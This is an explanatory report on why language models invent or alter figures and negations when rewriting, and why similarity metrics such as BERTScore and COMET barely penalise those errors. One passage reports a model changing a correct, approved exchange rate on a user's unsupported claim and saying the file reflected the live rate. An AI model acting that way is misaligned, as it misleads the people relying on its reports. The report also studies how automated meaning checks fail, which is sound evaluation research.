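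The trained versions repeated the same figures in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the version with all three types of training, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of those by the version trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing. Neither figure appeared in any summary by the original model. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that the model has learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and fills in standard values regardless of the source.

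In one case, the source stated that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts of money. The original model repeated the 142% correctly. The version with all three types of training reported growth of 14% and data centre revenue of USD 1.1 billion.

Half of the 240 sources had no absolute amounts, so for those texts the test measured whether the model invented a figure rather than whether it changed one. When the source did have amounts, the program still flagged overt inventions in 69.2% of summaries by the version with 1,000 examples and in 91.7% by the version with all three types of training.

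### Did training in arithmetic make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training in arithmetic increased the number of invented figures. The version with calculations had also been trained on more examples (3,500 against 1,000), so they trained a control version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. The control version invented overt amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, 26.2 percentage points lower than the version with calculations. If the amount of training were the cause, the two rates should have been similar.

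However, the control version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, including in all 27 synthetic cases that Li and Liu inspected. A summary that repeats one correct sentence has less room for an invented figure, so the 64.6% is probably too low and the difference of 26.2 points too large. Li and Liu acknowledge the problem with the 64.6% but maintain that the difference is unaffected. That does not follow, because they calculated the difference from the 64.6%.

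The effect of the calculations is also hard to separate from that of the 500 questions about financial concepts, because no version added only one of them to the financial writing. The evidence that training on financial writing caused invented figures is much stronger, because their rate rose from almost nothing to 82.5% with no calculations involved.

Another experiment suggests that poor arithmetic was not the main cause. The original model got none of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, yet it rarely invented a figure in a summary. A version that Li and Liu trained only on calculations got 32% of them right. They did not report how that version summarised, so it is unclear whether better arithmetic alone would have changed the summaries.

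These results come from one small model trained on one set of mostly synthetic examples. A larger model might keep to the source better, or it might invent figures that are more plausible and harder to detect. Because the same values kept appearing, Li and Liu inferred that the model had memorised the stock figures, but they did not trace the figures to specific training examples.

### Long inputs and varied edits

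The best evidence about long inputs comes from another experiment by Laban and colleagues. They took documents from five fields, such as accounts and calendars, and made six versions of each, ranging in length from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. GPT 5.4 then made the same edits to every version.

After two edits, the score was 97.3 for the shortest documents and 90.1 for the longest. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. For each extra 1,000 tokens, the score fell by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Only the length differed, so this is good evidence that longer documents make errors more likely, although the score again covers all kinds of damage.

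Irrelevant material had a similar but smaller effect. When Laban and colleagues removed the unnecessary files from the main experiment, GPT 5.4's score after 20 edits rose from 71.5 to 77.8. With tools to read, write and run code, the model's score fell to 68.3. The models still rewrote many files by hand instead of making targeted changes, and using the tools gave them more text to process.

The variety of edits also mattered in a smaller experiment, where GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating one pair of edits ten times but 66.9 after working through different pairs. Edits that involved splitting, merging or categorizing material had slightly lower scores than local changes to the text, but these correlations were very weak and came from one model.

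### Split numbers and weak handling of negation

Errors could also occur when a model splits a number into several tokens, because it generates them one after another and a single wrong token changes the figure. This explanation is plausible, but it does not establish how often models change a digit when they copy a figure from a source.

One result from DELEGATE-52 counts slightly against the idea that the way models split numbers causes copying errors. When GPT 5.2 made single round trips, documents with more numbers lost less than documents with fewer, and natural prose did worse than structured text. The opposite would be more likely if models had particular difficulty copying numbers. But documents full of numbers also tend to be repetitive and highly structured, which may make them easier to edit. A proper test would train the same model with two ways of splitting numbers and compare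 how often each version changed a figure. Neither Laban and colleagues nor Li and Liu did this.

Evidence about negation is also indirect. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, accuracy depended on how a negation was worded. A model with this weakness might misread a negative sentence and then rewrite it incorrectly. But a model could fail at logic questions and still do well at rewriting a leaflet, or the reverse. Tang and colleagues found omitted negations in actual translations, but those came from older systems. Claude Haiku's reversal of the student's argument shows that a more recent model can make such an error, but it doesn't show that weak handling of negation was the cause.

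To test this cause, researchers could have a model rewrite pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, then compare how often the meaning changed with and without the negation. If it changed more often in the negative sentences, the negation would be the likely reason. Repeating the test with similar pairs placed in short and long texts would show whether length makes the problem worse.

### False corrections from users

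A model can also replace a correct figure because a user gives it wrong information. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how models respond to false claims about work that is already correct. In one case, a user told GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52, that an approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The model had the file changed and said it now reflected the live rate, although the only evidence was a line the user had pasted.

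The model made this change on purpose, so it is a different problem from a slip in rewriting and needs a different check. Comparing the old and new files would show that the rate had changed, but only the official source of exchange rates could show whether the user was right.

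## Why does BERTScore hardly move when a figure or a "not" changes?

BERTScore did badly on the long documents that Laban and colleagues tested. Even in a single sentence, a changed figure or a lost "not" lowers the score very little because of how BERTScore calculates it.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to improve on older metrics, such as BLEU and METEOR, that mostly count shared words. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second keeps the meaning. BERTScore gives credit for words with similar meanings, which makes it more tolerant of rewording but also of some errors.

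### How BERTScore works

BERTScore usually compares a candidate with a reference, but the same calculation works with the source if both texts are in the same language. It has five steps:

1. A program splits both texts into tokens.
2. A language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a contextual embedding for each token.
3. The program compares every token in the candidate with every token in the reference. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).
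4. For each token, the program keeps only the similarity to the closest token in the other text.
5. It averages these best matches. The average over the candidate's tokens is the precision, and the average over the reference's tokens is the recall.

Precision falls when the candidate contains something that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the candidate leaves something out. The usual final score, F1, combines the two:

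F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, and its scores agreed with human ratings better than most existing metrics did. But a metric can do well on such a test and still miss rare errors, because one reversed sentence hardly affects a system's average quality.

### A false copy can beat a true paraphrase

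The similarities in this example are assumed, not measured. Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "It is safe to take this medicine with milk or fruit juice, but always swallow each tablet whole." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the sentence has 20 tokens.

One candidate copies the sentence but adds "not", so it begins "It is not safe to take this medicine". Every other token matches perfectly, and the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.5, so the precision is 20.5 ÷ 21, or 0.976. The recall is 1 because every token in the original also appears in the copy.

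Another candidate is a faithful paraphrase: "It is fine to have this drug with milk or fruit juice, but always swallow every pill intact." Fourteen tokens match perfectly, and the six replaced words match with a similarity of 0.8. Precision and recall are both (14 + 6 × 0.8) ÷ 20, or 0.94.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False copy with an added "not" | 0.976 | 1 | 0.988 |
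| Faithful paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

To accept the paraphrase, a user has to set the pass mark at 0.94 or lower, and the false copy will then pass too.

The result does not depend much on the value of 0.5. Even if "not" had a similarity of 0 to every token in the original, the false copy would still score 0.976. The assumption that all the other matches are perfect is less realistic, because adding "not" changes the context of the words around it, and therefore their embeddings. But the other matches would have to fall to about 0.95 on average before the two candidates scored the same.

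Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found a similar problem in real translations. For each German sentence, they used a faulty machine translation into English and two correct translations. One of the correct translations was a human edit of the machine's output, and the other was independent of it.

When the edited version served as the reference, the faulty translation shared most of the reference's words, much like the false copy above. For six of the seven types of error, BERTScore scored the correct translation higher in only 44% to 50% of cases, which is no better than guessing. For the seventh type, untranslated words, it did so in 73% of cases.

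When the independent translation served as the reference, BERTScore gave the correct candidate the higher score in 97% to 100% of cases. The two candidates in that test had similar wording, so the errors were the main difference between them. BERTScore can therefore detect an error when the wording is otherwise similar, but a difference in wording can easily outweigh the error. Hanna and Bojar's error types have no separate categories for numbers or negations, so the results for those could be different.

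Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested negations directly, but with models that compute one embedding for a whole sentence. Eight of nine models rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score. The overall results were better. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time.

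Zhang and colleagues also give examples of BERTScore's mistakes. They ranked 560 translations by similarity to their references. A translation that had "Tuesday" where the reference had "Monday" came 135th by BERTScore but 413th by human ratings. Another, which correctly converted a man's height from "5ft 11in" to "1,80 metres", came 551st by BERTScore but 124th by human ratings.

The sentence about the man's height also differed from its reference in other ways, which may have lowered its score. Still, these examples show that BERTScore can rank a sentence with the wrong day far above one with a correct conversion. They don't show how common such mistakes are, because Zhang and colleagues chose them for their conflicting rankings.

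### Why one wrong token costs so little

In the example of the false copy, averaging is the main reason the score hardly moves. The added "not" is one token in 21, so it contributes less than 5% of the precision, however important it is to the meaning. The effect shrinks as the text gets longer, and adding the same "not" to a text of 200 tokens would give an F1 of 0.999. Scoring each sentence separately would prevent this dilution, but a false copy of a sentence could still score higher than a paraphrase of it.

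The matching also does not directly account for sentence structure. A token can match any token in the other text, regardless of position, and several tokens can match the same one. If a candidate changes "5 mg in 24 hours" to "24 mg in 5 hours", every token still has a counterpart. If a candidate adds a second "not" to a sentence that already has one, the new "not" can match the old one with little loss in score.

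BERTScore can detect these changes only through its contextual embeddings, which reflect them to some extent. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore would score a true paraphrase above a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also tests a stricter form of matching that finds the best overall pairing of words between the two texts. This did not consistently improve agreement with human ratings, but the comparison covered translation quality in general, not reversed statements or changed figures specifically.

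Another reason is that words that can replace each other in a sentence tend to have similar embeddings, even when their meanings are opposite. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from their context, and "more" and "less" fit many of the same contexts. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) describes the same difficulty with older word embeddings. If "less" replaces "more" in the leaflet's dose limit, BERTScore will probably match the two words with a high similarity. The same applies to "5" and "8", which can both come before "mg".

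Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked for this effect in three other language models, using 1,000 synonym pairs and 1,000 antonym pairs. Cosine similarity hardly distinguished the two groups in most layers. But a simple classifier trained on the embeddings from Llama 3.1 recognised antonyms with up to 98% accuracy.

The embeddings therefore contained the information, but cosine similarity did not reflect it. This suggests that retraining could help, as Anschütz and colleagues tried with their metric NegBLEURT. However, Diera and Scherp measured cosine similarity on isolated word pairs and used models of a different type from BERT. Embeddings of words in full sentences might differ more.

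Numbers have another problem, because BERT splits many of them into pieces. It turns "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so no single token stands for the whole value. BERTScore can also match each piece separately, and the decimal point may match the full stop at the end of a sentence.

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, found that BERT's embeddings captured the size of numbers less exactly than ELMo's, which are built from individual characters. BERT's splitting of numbers into pieces may explain this, but the two models also differ in other ways.

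### Do rarity weighting and rescaling help?

BERTScore has an option that gives rare tokens more influence on the average. The weight of a token is its inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf = −log(share of reference sentences that contain the token)

The program multiplies each token's best-match score by the token's weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. A token that appears in every reference sentence has a weight of 0, and a rare token has a high weight.

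Weighting tokens by inverse document frequency can make BERTScore more sensitive to a changed figure, but is likely to make it less sensitive to a changed "not". Suppose "not" appears in one reference sentence in 10, and a particular figure appears in one in 1,000. With natural logarithms, "not" has a weight of 2.3 and the figure has a weight of 6.9. If the other tokens have an average weight of 4, "not" counts for less than an average token and the figure counts for more.

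With these weights, the F1 of the false copy rises from 0.988 to 0.993. The paraphrase's F1 would probably fall, because it replaces words such as "medicine" and "tablet", which are rarer than words like "is" and "to". If the six replacements and the words they replace each had a weight of 6, in sentences with a total weight of 80, the paraphrase would fall from 0.94 to 0.91, even further behind the false copy.

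A changed figure would lower the score more. Suppose "50" replaces "5" in the 15-token sentence "Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees," and the two figures have a similarity of 0.9. The F1 is 0.993 without weighting and 0.989 with weights of 6.9 for "5" and "50" and 4 for the other tokens. Weighting increases the penalty for a tenfold overdose, but the score is still very high.

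Even this benefit depends on the figure being rare, since a common figure such as "5" may have no more weight than an ordinary word. A rare figure can also lose its advantage if the model splits it into common tokens, because the program weights tokens rather than whole numbers.

Zhang and colleagues found that rarity weighting helped with image captions, but little or not at all with translations. The software leaves it off by default, as the sample output in PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score* shows.

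Rescaling has a different purpose, which is to make scores easier to read. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's creators, explains that raw scores often fall between 0.85 and 0.95 when the program uses the large version of RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT. The program can spread them out with this formula:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. In one example in the note, rescaling lowers an average from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies that b is about 0.838. With that value, the false copy's score falls from 0.988 to 0.93, and the paraphrase's from 0.94 to 0.63.

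Rescaling makes the gap look much larger but doesn't change the order of the scores, because it subtracts the same number from every score and then divides by the same positive number. The false copy therefore still scores higher than the paraphrase.

### How FinNuE tests BERTScore on figures

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore on financial text, beginning with three sentences reporting revenue increases of 3.56%, 4% and 40%. The 4% sentence scored 0.9764 against the 40% sentence but only 0.9639 against the 3.56% sentence. BERTScore therefore rated two sentences as more similar when their figures differed tenfold than when they differed by 0.44 percentage points.

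Huang and colleagues count six tokens in each of the sentences with "4%" and "40%". If the other five match perfectly, a score of 0.9764 implies that "4" and "40" have a similarity of about 0.86. Averaging over six tokens reduces that difference of 0.14 from a perfect match to about 0.024.

To test more figures, they collected 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and the annual reports of 55 large listed companies. They changed one figure at a time, either randomly or by rule. The random changes mostly raised or lowered the figure by up to 100% and produced nine variants of each sentence. The rule-based changes included adding a decimal place, editing the last digit, moving a date and converting "110 million" to "0.11 billion".

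Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove sets with too many invalid or implausible variants. This left 14,651 sets with random changes and 23,730 with rule-based changes. They ran three tests on them:

- **Triplets:** whether the variant with the closest figure scores higher against the original sentence than the variant with the furthest figure.
- **Ranked lists:** whether the scores put all the variants of a sentence in order of their numerical distance from the original. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.
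- **Cross-sentence pairs:** whether, given two different sentences and one variant of each, the pair with the smaller numerical difference scores higher.

They computed BERTScore with a standard version of BERT and with FinBERT, a version that had extra training on financial documents.

| Test | BERT, random changes | BERT, rule-based changes | FinBERT, random changes | FinBERT, rule-based changes |
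|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets | 92.1% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| Ranked lists (tau) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Cross-sentence pairs | 67.3% | 48.2% | 67.7% | 48.6% |

FinBERT's results differ from BERT's by less than two percentage points, so training on more financial text did not make the metric noticeably more sensitive to figures. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found something similar with 13 models that compute embeddings for whole sentences. The models had to match a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, to one of two answers that differed only in the figure. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the models trained for finance had no clear advantage.

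### Does BERTScore ignore the size of a number?

Huang and colleagues' triplet results suggest that BERTScore does respond to the size of a number, although they conclude that it "largely ignores numerical magnitude". With random changes, BERTScore was right 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for a metric unaffected by size. A tau of 0.54 also means that it put roughly 77% of pairs of variants in the correct order. The score often moves in the right direction, but too little for a user to recognise that a figure is wrong.

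Hanna and Bojar found equally small changes in BERTScore when they tested it on English learners' essays. Leaving one error in a corrected sentence lowered its average score from 0.850 to 0.841. Using a different editor's correct version of the same sentence changed the average more, to 0.865.

The 92% could reflect how the figures are written rather than how well BERT's embeddings represent size, because a figure that changes a lot often looks different too, for instance by gaining a digit. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found a strong link between written form and similarity in 24 sentence-embedding models. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Across all 24, the average tau between similarity and physical closeness was only 0.36.

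The cross-sentence result of 48.2% looks like guessing, but the answers that Huang and colleagues treat as correct are open to dispute. They order the pairs by absolute difference, even when the figures measure different things. By that rule, a rise in a company's revenue from $1,000,000 to $1,000,100 is a bigger change than a rise in a share price from $50 to $100, though most investors would probably consider the second change bigger.

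Sentence length also affects this test, because BERTScore is an average and the same change lowers the score less in a long sentence than in a short one. The low result is good evidence that users should not compare scores across different sentences, but it does not show that the changes had no effect on the score.

The rule-based tests also mishandle units, because Huang and colleagues define the value of a figure as the number alone. "15%" and "15M" both have a value of 15. "1 week" has the same value as "1 month" but a different value from "7 days", and replacing "110 million" with "0.11 billion" counts as a large change. A metric that handled these conversions correctly would score lower as a result. Huang and colleagues do not give separate results for each rule, so it is unclear how much this affected the scores.

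They attribute the high score for "4%" and "40%" to the shared digit, which they say leads BERTScore to match "4" with "40", but they did not test this explanation separately. BERT treats "4" and "40" as single tokens, each with its own embedding, so it does not process the shared digit as a separate unit. Since each sentence contains only one number, "4" might well have matched any other number in the same place.

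BERT did not split "4" or "40", so splitting numbers into pieces does not explain the high score either. It may explain part of the lower score for "3.56%", which has two more tokens to match. That figure is also a decimal, while "4" and "40" are whole numbers.

A fairer test would compare "4%" with both "30%" and "40%". All three are whole numbers with one token each, but 30 is closer to 4 in value, while 40 contains the digit 4. If "40%" scored higher across many such examples, the shared digit would be a likely explanation.

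Research on other models gives some support to the idea. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked large language models to rate the similarity of pairs of whole numbers. The ratings reflected both the numerical difference and the number of character edits needed to turn one number into the other. BERT may behave differently, because it is a smaller model of another type and BERTScore compares its embeddings directly rather than using ratings.

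Huang and colleagues ran their three tests only with a basic version of BERT and with FinBERT. Zhang and colleagues recommend the large version of RoBERTa for English, which could give different percentages. But BERTScore would still match tokens without regard to sentence structure and average over all of them.

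## Do other similarity metrics do better, and can they be retrained?

Researchers have retrained some of the alternatives to BERTScore on planted errors. Several now react strongly to negations, but progress on numbers has been much smaller.

### Metrics that count shared words

ROUGE and BLEU compare a candidate with a reference by counting the words they share. ROUGE-1, the simplest version, counts single words. The leaflet's sentence "Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees" has 14 words. If a candidate has "50" instead of "5", the other 13 words still match and the score is 0.93. Changing "mg" to "milligrams" also gives 0.93, although the meaning stays the same.

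BLEU counts sequences of one to four words, so a single changed word lowers the score more. Replacing "5" with "50" breaks 4 of the sentence's 11 four-word sequences and lowers the score to 0.78. Writing "milligrams" has the same effect. If the candidate drops "Do not", every remaining sequence still matches, and BLEU only penalizes the shorter length. The score is 0.85, so an instruction to exceed the limit scores higher than a correct sentence with "milligrams".

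Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, examined what these scores measure, using summaries from a 2008 evaluation in which experts had marked the phrases that expressed the same information. On average, matches between such phrases accounted for only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore.

Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by type of word. Words that indicate the topic, such as nouns and names, accounted for 71% of ROUGE-1 and 58% of BERTScore. Numerals accounted for less than 2% of either score, so a summary could get every figure wrong and still score almost as well. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect whether two summaries discuss the same topic, and much less whether they contain the same information. For example, ROUGE-1 would give "Nadal beat Federer yesterday" a perfect score against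 one of their references, "Federer beat Nadal yesterday".

### Metrics trained on human ratings

BLEURT and COMET are trained to predict human ratings of translations, rather than using a fixed formula. BLEURT processes the reference and the candidate with BERT, and a final layer turns the result into a score. COMET, a metric for translations, computes embeddings of the source, the candidate and the reference, and a trained layer combines them.

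A metric trained on human ratings could learn to score a sentence much lower for one missing "not", but only if its training data contain enough of these errors and the raters marked them down. In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, gave 0.67 to a sentence that reversed the meaning of its reference.

Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, tested five metrics based on language models, including BLEURT, BERTScore and NUBIA. They used a program to negate sentences in news articles and scored the results against the originals. They expected a sharp drop, but the average score was 0.65 for NUBIA, 0.77 for BLEURT, and between 0.81 and 0.86 for BERTScore and the remaining two. BLEU, included for comparison, was in the same range.

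Koch and colleagues conclude that no metric behaved appropriately. But they scored no faithful paraphrases, so it is unclear whether 0.65 is low enough to distinguish a negated text from a faithful one. They also had no human ratings for comparison. The negation program, which its creators described as experimental, may have negated only part of some long sentences.

### Does the score fall, and does it fall enough?

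A metric can pass one kind of test and fail another. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics by adding increasing amounts of an error to correct texts. A metric passed if its score kept falling. The paper does not list negation as a weakness, but even a tiny fall in score counted as a pass.

He and colleagues also tried to find errors automatically. A program changed or deleted one token at a time in a correct translation, each time choosing the edit that kept BERTScore highest. Many of the successful edits changed numbers, articles or pronouns. In one case, replacing "seven" coworkers with "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. But when they turned these patterns into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the rules did not reliably produce errors that BERTScore missed.

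In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) measured whether the scores from 14 metrics fell when a translation contained a planted error, and by how much. They translated 1,000 sentences from ten languages into English, corrected the translations where necessary, and made altered copies with one error each. This produced 31,000 examples with 35 types of change, from a missing full stop to a wrong number.

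Accuracy in this test is the share of cases in which a metric scores the original translation higher than the altered copy. For critical errors, which include negations, antonyms and wrong numbers, accuracy was 80% for BLEU, 96% for COMET, 98% for BERTScore and 99% for BLEURT-20. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that compares the candidate with the source without a reference, reached only 84% and did poorly on numbers.

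These high percentages come from an easy comparison, because the two translations were identical except for the error. Someone who checks a single candidate has no correct twin to compare it with, and has to decide whether the score itself is too low. The size of the fall therefore matters, and Karpinska and colleagues measured it as follows:

sensitivity = (score of translation − score of altered copy) ÷ (score of translation − score of empty output)

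Suppose a translation scores 0.80, a copy with a wrong number scores 0.76 and an empty output scores 0. The wrong number lowers the score by 0.04 and the empty output lowers it by 0.80, so the sensitivity is 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 0.05. A sensitivity of 1 means the error lowers the score as much as deleting the whole sentence. Karpinska and colleagues call the ratio a rough estimate because it depends heavily on how a metric scores an empty output.

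BERTScore had a sensitivity of 0.044 to wrong numbers and 0.33 to writing the sentence in lower case. Across all the metrics based on language models, sensitivity was at most 0.07 to a wrong number and at least 0.086 to repeating the last word four times, so they penalised an obvious typing error more than a false figure. In the leaflet, a tenfold overdose is arguably worse than no sentence at all, so the ideal sensitivity would be above 1.

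### Wrong numbers in translations chosen by COMET

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) examines errors that a translation model made itself, unlike DEMETR, where researchers planted the errors. The model translated each sentence 100 times, working between German and English. A program scored each translation against the others and kept the one with the highest average score. Amrhein and Sennrich then checked the numbers in the chosen translations by hand.

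When the program used BLEU for scoring, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong. With COMET, 7.2% were wrong for the 2020 version and 16.6% for the 2021 version. In one example, a musician left a band in 1970 in the source, but in 1980 in the translation chosen with COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several such cases where most of the 100 candidate translations had the correct number.

They also changed one item at a time in correct translations and measured the effect on the average score from the 2020 version of COMET:

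| Change | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |

A wrong noun therefore lowered the score at least five times as much as a wrong number. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, which is also more than a wrong number lowered the score. As with BERTScore, an acceptable change in wording can affect the score more than an error does. When Amrhein and Sennrich used human translations for comparison instead of the model's 100 attempts, all the penalties were larger, but those for wrong numbers were still much smaller than those for wrong nouns.

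They then retrained COMET. They changed digits in numbers and letters in names in about 61,000 translations, lowered their human ratings by a fixed amount, and added them to about 640,000 ordinary examples. With the largest deduction, several kinds of number error lowered the metric's score more than the same change to a noun. The retrained metric agreed with human ratings about as well as before.

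However, replacing one digit still had too small an effect on the score. When the retrained metric was used to choose among the 100 translations, the numbers matched the source more often than before, but less often than with BLEU. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers too similarly for a little extra training to separate them. They did not test this, but they found that adding more altered examples brought no further improvement.

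### Training a metric on negations

Anschütz and colleagues took a similar approach to negation. Their program first analyses the grammar of a sentence to find its main verb and any negation. It then follows one of three rules:

- If the sentence has a negation, the program removes it and adjusts the verb, so that "I didn't know what to do" becomes "I knew what to do".
- If the main verb is an ordinary verb, the program adds "do not", "does not" or "did not".
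- If the sentence has an auxiliary such as "will" or "is", the program negates that.

The program handles only negated verbs and makes some mistakes. For example, when it removes the negation from "I have not yet been there", it doesn't replace "yet" with "already".

The program produced only 2,110 of the roughly 17,000 negated pairs in the training set. Almost all the others came from a collection of Wikipedia claims paired with false versions. The false versions often contain a negation or an antonym. Anschütz and colleagues used another model to write a faithful paraphrase of each original sentence, then added a copy of every pair with the two sentences swapped. This produced 68,780 pairs, half of them negated and half equivalent.

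They gave the negated pairs a score of 0 and the equivalent pairs a score of 1. To preserve the metric's other abilities, they added 9,264 translations with human ratings. They set aside a fifth of the data for development and testing, and trained a very small version of BLEURT on the rest for 500 steps to produce NegBLEURT. They also trained NegMPNet, a negation-aware version of a model that computes sentence embeddings.

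The table shows their sensitivities on DEMETR.

| Planted change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet (before training) | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word misspelled | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

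Reversing a sentence's meaning lowers the NegBLEURT score almost as much as deleting the sentence. The metric's higher sensitivity to antonyms suggests that it learned to do more than look for the word "not". But a wrong number still lowers the score less than a third as much as a spelling mistake does.

Anschütz and colleagues retrained a much smaller model than BLEURT-20, whose results they copied from the DEMETR study. The difference between 0.15 and 0.93 therefore reflects both the new training and the different starting model. The same applies to the difference on shuffled words, where NegBLEURT's sensitivity is far lower. In a separate comparison based on the test by Koch and colleagues, NegBLEURT reacted much more strongly to negation than an earlier BLEURT model did, which suggests that the training worked.

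The small apparent improvement for numbers, 0.09 against 0.05, may be due to chance. Anschütz and colleagues retrained the metric several times, leaving out one source of data each time, and its sensitivity to numbers varied between 0.04 and 0.11. Leaving out just 399 of the training and development examples raised it from 0.09 to 0.11.

DEMETR also contains no faithful rewrites that drop a "not", such as "The most you can give in 24 hours is 5 mg", so it can't show how NegBLEURT treats them. A metric that reacts strongly to a missing negation might reject them.

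### What the training cost, and what it left unchanged

NegMPNet gives a cleaner comparison because Anschütz and colleagues tested the same model before and after training it on negations. Its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, but its sensitivity to numbers rose only from 0.01 to 0.02.

It also made the embeddings worse at retrieval, which means finding relevant documents for a query. On a standard set of tests, the average retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Scores for sorting texts into categories rose from 65.1 to 70.8, and the overall average fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.2. The retrieval losses were very uneven. On SciFact, a test of finding scientific evidence about a claim, the score fell from 65.6 to 30.8.

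One possible reason is that a document that contradicts a claim is still relevant to it. Someone searching for evidence that a drug works also needs the trials in which it did not. A model that places contradictory texts far apart will find fewer of those trials. The same embeddings may therefore not suit both document search and checking rewrites, and an organisation that does both could use a separate model for each.

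Amrhein and Sennrich trained COMET on wrong numbers and names, and Anschütz and colleagues trained their models on negations. Neither team showed that its training also corrected the other weakness, and the NegMPNet results suggest that it does not. A metric probably needs training examples of every type of error it has to detect. *INVAR-Agri* mentions SMAUG, a program that plants errors in numbers, names and negations, so producing mixed training data is feasible. But the paper also notes that even a strong reference-free translation metric missed antonyms and removed negations in an earlier test.

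### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results come from models that are several years old. The newer tests show progress on negation, but similarity scores are still unreliable for deciding whether a rewrite has kept its meaning.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check used in a working AI system. The check compares an instruction with a rewritten version by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and raises an alarm if the similarity is below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that did not, and it accepted all of them. One rewrite it wrongly accepted changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", with a similarity of 0.96.

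A stricter threshold would not have separated the altered instructions from the faithful ones, because their scores overlapped. The altered instructions scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. In two sets of examples, a faithful rewrite scored higher than one with a negation error in only 43% and 44% of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. For changed quantities and units, the figures were 16% and 7%, so rewrites with these errors usually scored higher than faithful ones.

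Differences in wording affected the scores more than the errors did, as with the false copy in the BERTScore example. Frias therefore also compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original. In these comparisons, the two best of nine model configurations scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

Some embedding models therefore do distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase, and tests that ignore differences in wording make them look worse than they are. But in real use, a checker has to handle candidates however much wording they share with their source. When Frias put one of the best models into the audited check, it did no better than chance on the original examples. These tests used only ten sentence pairs per condition, labelled by one person, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

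Researchers also continue to retrain embedding models on negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses examples written by a large language model to train for negation and hedging. The training does not cover numbers.

Newer embedding models handle numbers better only in some formats. In the question-matching test by Deng and colleagues, models built on large language models were right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for older types. NV-Embed-v2, one of the stronger models, reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8 but 49% on four-digit whole numbers, which is no better than guessing. It might therefore handle a dose of "0.8 mg" better than a price of "3,035 dollars". But these percentages do not directly measure how well the models would compare a rewrite with its source.

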